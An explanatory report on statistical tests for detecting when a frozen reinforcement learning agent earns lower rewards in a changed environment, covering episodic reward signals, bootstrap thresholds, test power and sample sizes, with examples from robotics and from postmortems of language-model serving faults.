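# Detecting when a fixed trained agent performs worse in a changed environment: individual and sequential tests

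## Fixed agents, episodes and the vocabulary of statistical tests

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by giving it numerical rewards for the results. Most research in the field concerns this training. But developers usually cannot let an agent that steers a car or doses insulin keep experimenting on passengers or patients, so they train it, freeze it, test it and then deploy it. After that, the agent stays the same, but its environment may change. The car's brakes may wear, the weather may turn, or the car may enter a region unlike any in its training, and the agent will keep applying the rules that suited earlier conditions.

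When an agent's rewards look lower than they used to be, something may have changed, or the agent may have had bad luck. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treated telling these apart as a statistical problem with two versions, a single test on a sample of new rewards and repeated tests on an agent that keeps running. In a blog post about the work, Greenberg writes that an alarm could prompt a human driver to take over, send a patient to a doctor, or give developers a record of the failure. Training may take millions of episodes, but Greenberg and Mannor want to detect a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure before even one episode ends.

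### Policies, rewards and episodes

An agent and its environment interact in discrete time-steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The sum of rewards in one run is the return of that run, so rewards of 2, 0 and 5 make a return of 7. Returns differ from run to run even when neither the agent nor the task has changed, which makes a drop in performance hard to detect.

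Many tasks break up naturally into episodes, which are runs that end and then start afresh. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. In this report, every episode has the same number of time-steps, $T$. Other tasks have no natural end, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions process control and robots with long working lives. For these tasks the return has to be a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, because a plain sum could grow without limit.

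Greenberg and Mannor need episodes only because they provide many independent copies of the same random process. They point out that even a machine that runs for its whole life without a reset can meet this requirement if recordings of other machines of the same kind exist, since each machine's life then counts as one episode.

The recordings form the reference dataset, a table of rewards with a row for each of $N$ episodes and a column for each of $T$ time-steps. The rewards come from a period when the agent performed acceptably, such as the trials before a product went on sale. The policy need not be the best possible one, because the dataset only has to represent this agent's normal performance.

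### What freezing the policy does

Murphy writes the probability of a complete run as a long product in which two kinds of factor alternate:

$$\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\; p_{\text{env}}(o_1 \mid \text{past})\; \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\; p_{\text{env}}(o_2 \mid \text{past}) \cdots$$

The factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of choosing action $a_t$ when the agent's internal state is $s_t$. The factor $p_{\text{env}}$ is the environment's probability of responding with observation $o_{t+1}$, given what has happened so far. During training, the $\pi$ factors change with every update, so the distribution of runs drifts even if the environment stays the same. Freezing the policy fixes these factors, which leaves an ordinary probability distribution over runs, and therefore over sequences of rewards. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) gives the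 formal version, in which a fixed policy induces a probability space of episodes. Greenberg and Mannor call the rewards $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$ a "decision-free" random process, where $X_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

For example, an agent might choose the left door with probability 0.7 and the right door with probability 0.3. The left door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the right door does so with probability 0.2, and otherwise the reward is 0. The agent then earns a reward with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. An observer who sees only the rewards can treat them as tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.41. If the left door's reward probability falls to 0.3, the probability of heads falls to 0.27. Because the agent's policy is fixed, this drop must come from the doors, whereas a drop during learning could also have come from a change in the agent.

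So a monitor can work from the rewards alone, without modifying the agent, seeing its code or internal state, or having a model of the environment. However, it cannot tell from the rewards which door caused a fall from 0.41 to 0.27. "Environment" here covers everything except the policy, so worn brakes count as a change in the environment even though they are part of the car.

### The rewards of a simulated cheetah

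The coin's tosses are independent and all have the same odds, which is rarely true of the rewards in a real control task. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained, fixed agent in HalfCheetah, a standard test task in which a two-dimensional cheetah in a physics simulator has to run as fast as it can. The reward is mainly the cheetah's speed, minus a usually smaller penalty for the force it uses. Each episode lasted 1,000 time-steps, and they averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 consecutive steps, which left 40 values per episode.

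In the HalfCheetah recordings, the variance of the rewards changed during the episode, was highest in the later parts, and had not settled by the end, after a thousand steps. Discarding the opening steps would therefore not have made the remaining rewards stationary, meaning that every step has the same distribution. This standard approach relies on convergence. If the environment is a Markov process (one whose next state depends only on the present state and action), a fixed policy turns it into a Markov chain, which under some further conditions converges to a stationary regime, but the convergence may be slow compared with the length of an episode.

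The rewards were also correlated over hundreds of time-steps. A cheetah that is running badly at one moment is likely to be running badly a little later, and an observer who sees only rewards has no other way of knowing its condition. The correlation between two steps depended on where in the episode they fell as well as how far apart they were. The autocorrelation function, which much of time-series analysis relies on, gives correlation by distance alone and so cannot describe these data. Describing them requires the full table of variances and correlations between all pairs of steps. This table has 820 distinct entries for 40 blocks and would have 500,500 for 1,000 single steps, which is a good reason to average the rewards into blocks first.

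Estimating so many numbers takes data, but perhaps less than expected. The estimation errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. When Greenberg and Mannor repeated some of their HalfCheetah tests with smaller reference datasets, 300 episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably, and results with 3,000 were nearly the same as those with 10,000.

### Why the usual tests do not fit

Textbook tests for a fall in the mean generally assume independent and identically distributed samples, or i.i.d. for short: no sample carries information about another, and all come from the same distribution. It is easy to work out how badly things can go when the independence fails. Take the 40 values of one episode, give each the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure, and a simpler pattern than the cheetah's). The variance of their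 average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{40}\,\bigl(1 + 39 \times 0.2\bigr) = 8.8 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{40}.$$

The forty values carry about as much information about the average as four and a half independent ones. A test that assumes the values are independent and their average is normally distributed will raise an alarm when the average is more than 1.645 standard deviations below its usual level, which should produce false alarms 5% of the time. Because the true standard deviation of the average is almost three times what the test assumes, false alarms occur about 29% of the time.

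Tests can also raise false alarms when rewards at different steps of an episode have different distributions. If the cheetah earns little while it gets up to speed, the average reward over the first hundred steps of any episode will be lower than the average over whole episodes. A test that ignores the position of a reward within the episode will then find a degradation even though the agent's performance hasn't changed.

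Reinforcement learning studies commonly satisfy the i.i.d. assumption by treating each episode as one sample, usually the sum of its rewards, because episodes are independent of one another. But the monitor must then wait for an episode to end before using any of its data, and the sum gives a time-step with little noise the same weight as a very noisy one. Greenberg and Mannor object to both the delay and the equal weighting. They keep the episode as the independent unit but use the table of variances and correlations to analyse the time-steps within it.

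### Hypotheses, errors and power

A simpler agent is enough to introduce the vocabulary of testing. A delivery robot tries to deliver one parcel per episode and earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It succeeded in 80% of the episodes in a very large reference dataset. At that rate, we would expect 16 successes in 20 episodes, but it succeeded in only 12 of its 20 recent episodes.

The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is the default assumption that nothing has changed and the success rate is still 80%. The alternative hypothesis, $H_A$, is the change one wants to detect, in this case a lower rate. A test is a rule for deciding from the data whether to reject $H_0$. Failing to reject $H_0$ does not show that it is true, because there may only have been too few data to reject it.

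A test can go wrong by rejecting a true $H_0$, which for a monitor is a false alarm. The significance level $\alpha$ is the highest probability of this that one will accept, often 5% or 1%. With an unchanged robot, 12 or fewer successes in 20 have a probability of 3.2%, and 13 or fewer have a probability of 8.7%. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the rule is therefore to raise the alarm at 12 or fewer, and the robot's recent record just triggers it. (Greenberg and Mannor use "significance" for $1-\alpha$, the probability of raising no false alarm, so a reader who turns to their paper will find the term reversed.)

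The p-value expresses the same comparison as a number, the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if $H_0$ is true. For 12 successes it is 0.032. Greenberg describes it in terms of seeing such small rewards "just by bad luck". The p-value is not the probability that the robot is fine. If the success rate has really fallen to 60% in 10 of 1,000 such checks, the rule will catch about 6 of the 10 and raise about 32 false alarms among the other 990. Most alarms are then false, even though each check of an unchanged robot has less than a 5% chance of raising one.

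The rate of catching 6 out of 10 reflects the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects $H_0$ when the alternative is true. Power increases with the size of the fall. For the robot, it is 23% if the success rate drops to 70%, 58% if it drops to 60%, and 87% if it drops to 50%. More episodes would raise all three figures, and a better-designed test can sometimes raise them using the same episodes.

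### The best test at a given level

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test is best when both hypotheses are fully specified. The test divides the probability of the observed data under $H_0$ by their probability under $H_A$ and rejects $H_0$ if this likelihood ratio falls below a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same or a lower probability of false alarm has greater power.

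Take the robot again, with $H_A$ saying that the success rate is now exactly 60%. For 12 successes and 8 failures the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{12}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{8} \approx 0.12,$$

so the record is about eight times as probable under the lower rate. Replacing one failure by a success multiplies the ratio by $8/3$, whichever episode it happens in. A threshold on the ratio is therefore the same thing as a threshold on the number of successes, and counting successes is the best that anyone can do with these data. The same reasoning goes through for 70%, 50% or any other rate below 80%. That is fortunate, because an operator seldom knows in advance how bad a degradation will be. An alternative that allows a whole range of values is called composite ("complex" in Greenberg and Mannor's paper), and in general there is no guarantee that a single test is best against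 all of it.

A plain sum is the best statistic for the robot because its episodes are independent and identically distributed. With rewards like the cheetah's, the likelihood ratio involves the variances and correlations, so a plain sum is no longer the best choice.

### Thresholds by resampling

The lemma gives the form of the test but not the threshold. For the robot, the threshold came from the binomial distribution. For most rewards the distribution of the statistic is unknown, and the bootstrap estimates it from data. We draw artificial samples from the recorded data with replacement (the same item may come up more than once), compute the statistic for each sample, and look at how the results are spread.

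Say that five reference episodes had returns of 7, 9, 10, 10 and 14, and that two new episodes have an average return of 8. How unusual is this? There are 25 equally likely ways of drawing two returns from the five, and three of them average 8 or less: 7 and 7, 7 and 9, 9 and 7. The estimated p-value is $3/25$, or 12%, which is no cause for alarm at the 5% level. Five episodes are of course far too few to rely on. With a realistic dataset one cannot list all the possibilities and draws some large number $B$ of samples at random instead. Greenberg and Mannor then count the artificial samples whose statistic is at or below the observed one and compute

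$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}.$$

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator keeps $p$ above zero. With 999 artificial samples, the smallest possible value is 0.001, so a stricter threshold requires more samples.

The bootstrap also assumes that the items one draws are i.i.d. Drawing single time-steps from the cheetah's recordings would produce artificial episodes whose rewards are real but no longer correlated. The averages of these episodes would vary too little, and the resulting threshold would cause the same false alarms as the independence-based test. The example above avoids this by drawing whole episodes. Greenberg and Mannor do the same with the full sequence of rewards, so each draw keeps its internal correlations. When the new data stop partway through an episode, they cut the last episode drawn at the same time-step.

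## How environments change and what counts as degradation

For a fixed agent, everything outside the policy counts as the environment, so changes can have very different sources. The source of a change affects which test suits it and what people can do after an alarm.

### Where the change lies

Changes can also occur in the agent's own system. When a car's brakes wear, the policy still presses the pedal as it learned to, but the car takes longer to stop. In *Position*, a paper arguing that deployed agents should keep learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe an industrial robot arm that repeats one task. The task looks unchanging, but the joints wear and the arm's accuracy drifts. They also simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint, and a policy that had stopped learning failed as the friction increased.

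An agent's surroundings can change because of unfamiliar weather, a new regulation or a shift in a market. Some of these changes recur. If developers recorded the reference dataset in summer, an ordinary winter may lower the rewards and trigger the alarm. They can add winter recordings, but winter episodes come in a long run rather than at random times, which fits poorly with the assumption that episodes are independent. The agent can also change its surroundings. Behdin and colleagues mention recommendation systems, which may change users' tastes by repeatedly suggesting the same kind of content.

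A car that enters a new geographic area reaches states that its training did not cover, even if nothing in the world has changed. The mix of situations in its recent episodes also differs from the mix in the reference dataset. A monitor that uses only rewards cannot distinguish a move to a new area from bad weather.

Moving an agent from a simulator to a real robot changes many things at once. Simulators get friction, mass and inertia slightly wrong, rendered images differ from camera images, and real sensors and motors have their own delays. Developers know when this change happened, so they only need an individual test to check whether the robot earns less reward than it did in simulation. Changes from wear and weather happen at unknown times, so they need a sequential test.

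People may also change the reward. If a company starts subtracting the cost of electricity from its delivery robot's reward, recorded rewards fall that day even though the robot delivers as many parcels as before. The company can then no longer fairly compare new rewards with old ones unless it can recalculate the old ones under the new rule.

### Abrupt and gradual change

An environment can change abruptly, as when a sensor fails between one time-step and the next, or gradually, as when brakes wear over months. Gradual changes are harder to detect. Suppose an agent's expected return drops by 3 points overnight. The average of its next 30 episodes will be about 3 points below normal. If the return instead falls by 0.1 points per episode, the thirtieth episode is also 3 points below normal, but the average of the 30 is only about 1.55 points below. Detecting the gradual drop will probably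 take longer, though the agent's return is only slightly below normal for part of that time.

Slow declines are a good reason to keep the reference dataset fixed. A monitor that compared each block of 30 episodes with the previous block would measure a drop of about 3 points, however long the decline lasted. After 300 episodes, the latest block is more than 28 points below the reference dataset.

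### What an alarm sets off

Greenberg and Mannor list four responses to an alarm: returning to manual control, retraining the agent, diagnosing the fault, and halting the agent. In medicine, manual control means referring the patient to a doctor. A driver who is paying attention can take the wheel within seconds, but retraining may take days, which is too late to help the passenger in the car. Halting is safe for a robot arm but may be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

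The response to an alarm also determines how much harm a false alarm does. If the alarm only saves a log for the developers, they can tolerate many false ones, but an alarm that stops a production line has to be right most of the time. An operator might therefore accept a higher false alarm rate for saving logs than for stopping the line.

Behdin and colleagues describe the usual retraining cycle as a sawtooth, in which performance decays to a minimum set by human experts, retraining restores it, and the decay begins again. Each retraining produces a new policy, and developers have to collect a new reference dataset before monitoring can resume, because recordings of the old policy do not show what is normal for the new one.

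### What counts as degradation

Let $\mu_t$ be the expected reward at time-step $t$ of an episode under the reference conditions. A degradation means that the expected rewards have become

$$\mu_t - \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \ge 0 \text{ for every } t, \quad \epsilon_t > 0 \text{ for at least one } t.$$

Greenberg and Mannor study two cases, one in which every step loses the same amount and one in which only some steps lose anything.

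Because the definition concerns expected rewards, a single failure is not a degradation. The delivery robot of the previous section fails in one episode out of five when nothing is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting individual failures, for robots that may fail even in seemingly normal conditions. An agent that becomes more erratic while its average reward stays the same has not degraded either. This is a limitation of the definition for tasks like insulin dosing, where wide swings are harmful, unless the reward already penalises them.

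A change in the environment can also raise the rewards. Greenberg and Mannor note that a test could easily detect changes in both directions, which would be useful because an improvement may mean that further training would be worthwhile.

Other changes affect how the environment behaves but not the rewards. Suppose the corridor floor becomes slippery and the delivery robot takes longer, but it still delivers 80% of its parcels. If the reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure, performance has not degraded. It would have degraded if the reward included a penalty for time. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), deliberately ignore changes that do not affect performance, which they consider less important in practice. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021)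 makes the same choice for prediction models, on the grounds that benign shifts give a human expert no reason to intervene.

A policy may partly compensate for a noisy sensor, so that its rewards hold up for now even though its margin for error has shrunk. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) calls such cases "silent degradation". They fall outside the definition above, and detecting them requires signals other than reward.

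The definition also leaves out mixed changes. If the expected rewards in a two-step episode go from 5 and 5 to 4 and 7, the first step is worse but the expected return rises from 10 to 11. Greenberg and Mannor saw a similar effect when they shortened the pole of a simulated pendulum. The average reward went up, but their tests raised alarms because rewards fell at the time-steps the tests weighted most. The alarms correctly indicated a changed environment, but an operator who cares only about the total reward would not call the change a degradation. Greenberg and Mannor count the alarms as a benefit because they may reveal a small change before it becomes harmful.

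### Falls too small to matter

Under this definition, any fall in expected reward is a degradation, however small, so a test with enough data will detect losses too small to matter to anyone. Suppose the delivery robot's success rate falls from 80% to 79%. A test on 20 episodes will raise an alarm about 4% of the time, only slightly more than the 3.2% when the rate is still 80%. A test on 10,000 episodes at the 5% level will detect the same drop about 80% of the time.

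Greenberg and Mannor's optimal test for a uniform fall can flag falls smaller than $\epsilon_0$, the smallest fall of interest in their alternative hypothesis. The test is the same for every value of $\epsilon_0$, and its threshold depends only on how the rewards behave when nothing has changed. They leave for future research a null hypothesis that permits a small degradation.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds the tolerance into the null hypothesis. It works with risk, for which higher values are worse. If $R_0$ is the risk under normal conditions and $\bar R_t$ the running risk at time $t$, a harmful degradation occurs when

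$$\bar R_t > R_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

for some $t$, where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is a tolerance that the operator sets beforehand. Smaller rises count as normal.

Tolerating some decline makes larger declines harder to detect. If the delivery robot's operator accepts any success rate down to 75%, a 5% test on 20 episodes raises an alarm at 11 or fewer successes instead of 12 or fewer, so the robot's recent record of 12 successes no longer triggers one. The chance of detecting a fall to 60% drops from 58% to 40%, and the operator needs more episodes to make up the difference.

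### A software fault around an unchanged model

The definition is harder to apply when a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same but the software that runs the model develops a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this kind affecting its Claude language models. In August 2025 users began to report worse answers, and the company traced the reports to "infrastructure bugs alone". One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in a compiler, could remove the most probable next piece of text from consideration.

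Whether the compiler bug changed the environment or the agent depends on what counts as the agent. A language model's policy is the probabilities with which it produces text, given the text it has received, and the bug changed those probabilities for identical inputs. If the agent is the weights alone, the serving software is part of its environment, as the brakes are for a driving policy, so the bug changed the environment. If the agent includes the serving software, its policy changed and it was no longer a fixed agent.

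A test on rewards works in either case, because the reference rewards came from the weights and the software working properly together, and a fall below them is a degradation wherever the fault lies. The boundary matters for diagnosis, because the argument that a fixed agent's losses must come from its environment holds only if "environment" includes the serving software. Engineers who forget this may look for the cause in users' requests when it is in their own servers.

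The routing bug also shows how a fault can be hard to detect in an average. At first, it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, this share reached 16% in the worst hour. Suppose that correctly routed requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 60% (both figures are invented). The overall success rate then falls by 0.16 percentage points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. At the 5% level, a test with 80% power would need about 390,000 independent requests to detect the smaller fall and about 1,000 to detect the larger.

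Real requests were not independent, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to reach the same server with follow-ups. This concentrated the harm on some users while others noticed nothing, so reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company rolled back two of the changes, corrected the routing, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

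Whether a change counts as a degradation can depend on what the reward measures, so someone has to decide that first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, lists three causes, one of which was a deliberate decision. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, Claude Code, to make it respond faster. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the decision about a month later. The change was a degradation if the reward measured only the quality of the code, but it might have been an improvement if the reward also penalised waiting.

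### Detecting change so that an agent can adapt

Much research on detecting change in reinforcement learning instead studies agents that are still learning. The purpose of an alarm is then to make the agent discard or revise what it has learned.

Canonaco and colleagues developed one method of this kind, NSD-RL, in 2020. Their agent improved its policy in small steps and collected 100 episodes at each step. Comparing average returns from two steps would mix changes in the task with changes in the policy. They therefore picked a third policy, $\pi_\mu$, close to both of the others, and estimated from each batch of episodes what $\pi_\mu$ would have earned. The estimate multiplies each return by the weight

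$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that collected the episode. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the method needs no model of the environment. (The published version weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point.) If the task has not changed, the two batches should give the same expected return for $\pi_\mu$, and a bootstrap test checks whether they do. Each rejection adds 1 to a running score and each non-rejection subtracts 1, with zero as the floor. A high enough score sets off the alarm, and the agent then resets its optimiser, the routine that sets the size of its learning steps, so that it learns faster again.

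In tests on a pendulum and on a car that has to escape from a valley, NSD-RL detected every change with no false alarms. Detection took an average of 3.7 to 4.8 learning steps, or roughly 370 to 480 episodes at 100 episodes per step, whereas Greenberg and Mannor aim for tens of episodes. The weights become unreliable when the two policies differ too much, so Canonaco and colleagues cut the learning rate to one five-hundredth of its initial value while they watched for a change, which nearly froze their learner. A fully frozen policy needs no correction, because every weight can be 1.

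Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, go further and let the detector choose actions. DARLING wraps an ordinary learning algorithm and, at regular intervals, suspends it for one episode to take actions uniformly at random. It records rewards and next states separately for each combination of state, action and time-step. If it detects a shift in the average of any record, it restarts the learner from scratch. Restarting discards much data that may still be valid. Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, propose deciding separately for each state and action how far back old observations remain usable.

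The random episodes let a learner detect changes that its current policy would never encounter. For example, an agent might always open the left of two doors and earn a reward half the time. If the right door's reward probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent's rewards stay the same, so its performance has not degraded. But it now misses 0.4 in expected reward at every choice. Gerogiannis and colleagues measure this loss as dynamic regret, the gap between the agent's expected return and that of the best policy for each episode. A learner can reduce this gap only if something makes it try the right door.

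DARLING's mathematical guarantees assume that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart. Most of the simulations, which ran for 50,000 episodes, broke these assumptions, but DARLING still earned more reward than the competing methods when changes were abrupt and performed well when they were gradual. The researchers also calculate that MASTER, an earlier method that detects changes through unexpectedly high regret, would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes before its detector could trigger in their simplest settings.

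Probing with random actions may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in a car with a passenger. Probing would also make the deployed agent depart from the policy its developers tested, and the rewards from those episodes would not be comparable with the reference dataset. A monitor of a frozen agent loses little by not probing, because a change that affects only actions the agent never takes and states it never reaches cannot lower its rewards.

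Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a trained agent is often a mistake. If rewards are available after deployment, they think the agent should learn from them, because a fixed policy will either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene. They cite Cursor Tab, a code completion tool that gathers feedback and updates its model every 1.5 to 2 hours, and which made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. They also cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, where a matching system that learns online brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. These are good cases for continual learning, but an exploratory mistake in them leads to a rejected suggestion or a poor match, while one in insulin dosing could do a patient much more harm. A learning agent also still needs monitoring, and Behdin and colleagues advise practitioners to track its performance online and keep a fallback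 policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly.

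## The individual test: one verdict on a sample of new rewards

One individual test is enough when the change happens at a known time, such as a move from a simulator to a real robot. Greenberg and Mannor call the problem this test solves Setup 1, and they also build their sequential test from it.

### What the test assumes and promises

Setup 1 starts with a fixed agent and its reference dataset. The agent then runs in the new environment for $n$ time-steps, which can be less than one episode. The test uses these $n$ rewards to determine whether the agent now earns less than in the original environment. If the two environments are identical, the probability of a false alarm must not exceed $\alpha$.

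This promise covers only identical environments, and it guarantees no particular power.

Episodes must also end by the same rule in both environments. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports two tasks in which all its policies succeeded more often on real robots than in simulation. In one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator stopped every run at a time limit, while human operators decided when to stop the real runs. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the success rate dropped to a similarly low level, so much of the difference probably came from the stopping rule.

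### The episodic signal

To state what they assume about the rewards, Greenberg and Mannor write $n = KT + \tau_0$, meaning $K$ complete episodes and the first $\tau_0$ steps of another. The rewards form an episodic signal if their joint probability density is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \left[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} f_T(x_{kT+1},\dots,x_{kT+T})\right] f_{\tau_0}(x_{KT+1},\dots,x_n),$$

where $f_T$ is the density of a whole episode's rewards and $f_{\tau_0}$ is the density of an episode's first $\tau_0$ rewards. Because the densities multiply, the episodes are independent, and because $f_T$ is the same function each time, they are identically distributed. The definition puts no restriction on $f_T$ itself, so it allows for correlated rewards like the cheetah's and does not require a normal distribution.

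Independence between episodes is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose developers recorded the reference episodes on many different days but collect nine new ones in a single afternoon, when the shared light and temperature give every pair of new returns a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average is then $1 + 8 \times 0.1 = 1.8$ times what it would be if the returns were independent, so a test designed for 5% false alarms will produce about 11%.

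### The bootstrap test step by step

The test works with any statistic, which is a single number computed from the $n$ rewards. The simplest choice is their mean, and the next section derives a better one. The procedure is:

1. Build an artificial sample by drawing $K$ whole reference episodes and the first $\tau_0$ rewards of one more.
2. Compute the statistic for this sample, and repeat both steps until there are $B$ results.
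3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile of these results, which is the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of them fall below. Declare a degradation if the statistic of the real sample is lower.

The test also reports the bootstrap p-value, $p = (1 + \text{count})/(1 + B)$. Declaring a degradation when $p$ is below $\alpha$ amounts to the same rule.

Cropping the last episode lets us test unfinished episodes fairly. If the new data consist of the first 100 steps of a HalfCheetah episode, every artificial sample is also the first 100 steps of an episode, so both include the low rewards from the cheetah's slow start. However, in this case there are only as many different artificial samples as reference episodes. With 300 reference episodes, a larger $B$ cannot give reliable information about events rarer than about one in 300.

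The procedure resamples only the reference data. Greenberg and Mannor remark that it could therefore be called a Monte Carlo simulation instead of a bootstrap. Because the new returns are not resampled, the test makes no use of their spread when the statistic is the mean.

Suppose the reference returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and four new episodes average 93. Averages of four episodes have a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$, so 93 is 1.4 standard deviations below the reference average. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, about 8% of the artificial samples will have an average that low. With $B = 999$, if 80 artificial samples do, then $p = 81/1000 = 0.081$, so a 5% test raises no alarm.

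If nine new episodes have the same average of 93, the standard deviation of the average is 3.3, so 93 is 2.1 standard deviations below normal. The count is about 17 and $p$ is about 0.02, so the test declares a degradation at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

These values of $p$ vary a little because the draws are random. In the example with four episodes, repeating the procedure with $B = 999$ would usually give a $p$ between 0.06 and 0.10. A larger $B$ reduces this variation, which matters when $p$ is close to the threshold.

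### How many episodes a test needs

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reference returns. With $K$ new episodes, a 5% test on the mean raises an alarm when the average return is below $\mu - 1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. If the expected return has fallen by $\delta$ standard deviations, the power of the test is

$$\Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{K} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Since $\Phi(0.842) = 0.8$, a power of 80% requires $\delta\sqrt{K} = 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487$, and hence

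$$K = \left(\frac{2.487}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{6.18}{\delta^2}.$$

A fall of one standard deviation takes about 7 episodes to detect, a fall of half a standard deviation takes 25, and a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 618. Halving the fall quadruples the number of episodes. Greenberg and Mannor want detection within tens of episodes. That is realistic for large falls but not for small ones, unless a better statistic than the mean reduces the noise.

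In robotics, trials are expensive and samples are small. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues write in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) that evaluations of robots that handle objects often have only 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. If a robot normally succeeds half the time, the standard deviation of a single result is 50 percentage points. By the formula, 10 trials then give 80% power only for drops in its success rate of about 39 points or more, and 60 trials only for drops of about 16 points or more. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats the TRI LBM Team's warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. That team used 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones for most combinations of task, policy and condition.

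More informative scores can reduce the number of trials a test needs. Snyder and colleagues point out that a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a performance gap that took 80 trials to establish with success-or-failure scores and only 18 with continuous ones. An operator who already records a detailed reward should therefore not reduce it to success or failure before testing.

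### When the test raises no alarm

Small samples also limit what an operator can conclude from a test that raises no alarm. With four new episodes, the 5% test detects a fall of half a standard deviation only 26% of the time, so an operator who treats the lack of an alarm as proof that the agent is fine will miss about three out of four falls of this size.

In the robot surgery paper *SimRetract* (2026), the SmolVLA policy grasped a surgical retractor in 80% of simulated trials and 74% of 50 real ones, while the ACT policy went from 52% to 48%. The paper presents both decreases as descriptive only. Even if we take the simulated rates as exact, the p-values are about 0.19 and 0.34, so neither result shows that the real robot does worse or that it does equally well. A test with 80% power to detect a fall from 80% to 74% would need roughly 290 real trials.

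A confidence limit is more informative than "no alarm". Suppose nine new episodes average 99, against a reference mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The 95% lower limit for the new expected return is $99 - 1.645 \times 3.33$, or about 93.5. If the standard deviation has not changed, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the expected return has fallen by less than 6.5 points.

### When only the spread changes

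Now suppose the new environment leaves the expected return at 100 but doubles the standard deviation to 20. The threshold still reflects the old standard deviation, so it is only $1.645/2 = 0.82$ standard deviations below the mean, and a 5% test raises an alarm about 21% of the time. Collecting more episodes does not help, because the threshold's distance from the mean shrinks at the same rate as the spread of the average.

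These alarms do not violate the guarantee of Setup 1, because the environments are not identical. A warning about a larger spread is useful in a task like insulin dosing, but the alarms will mislead an operator who reads every one as a fall in expected rewards. The operator can check both the mean and the standard deviation of the new returns to see whether expected rewards fell or the spread grew.

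Another option is to change the null hypothesis. Snyder and colleagues test whether one mean is higher than another, and they list comparing a single policy under changed task conditions as one use of their method. To detect degradation, the null hypothesis would be that the mean score in the new environment is at least as high as in the old one. The two distributions could otherwise differ in any way, as long as scores stay within known limits. An agent whose scores keep the same mean but double in spread would satisfy this null hypothesis, so the bound on false alarms would still apply. Their test is sequential, so a later section covers it with the other anytime-valid tests.

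Welch's t-test, which is common in robotics, also compares means and estimates a separate variance for each sample. Its false alarm rate is only approximately right, and Snyder and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor with the small samples typical of robotics.

### How large the reference dataset should be

The bootstrap test treats the average of the reference dataset as if it were the true expected return. With $N$ reference episodes, that average has its own standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If nothing has changed, the difference between the new average and the reference average has a variance of $\sigma^2(1/K + 1/N)$, but the test allows only for $\sigma^2/K$. Its real false alarm rate at a nominal 5% is

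$$\Phi\left(\frac{-1.645}{\sqrt{1 + K/N}}\right).$$

For 50 new episodes and 100 reference episodes, this is about 9%. If the two samples are the same size, it is about 12%.

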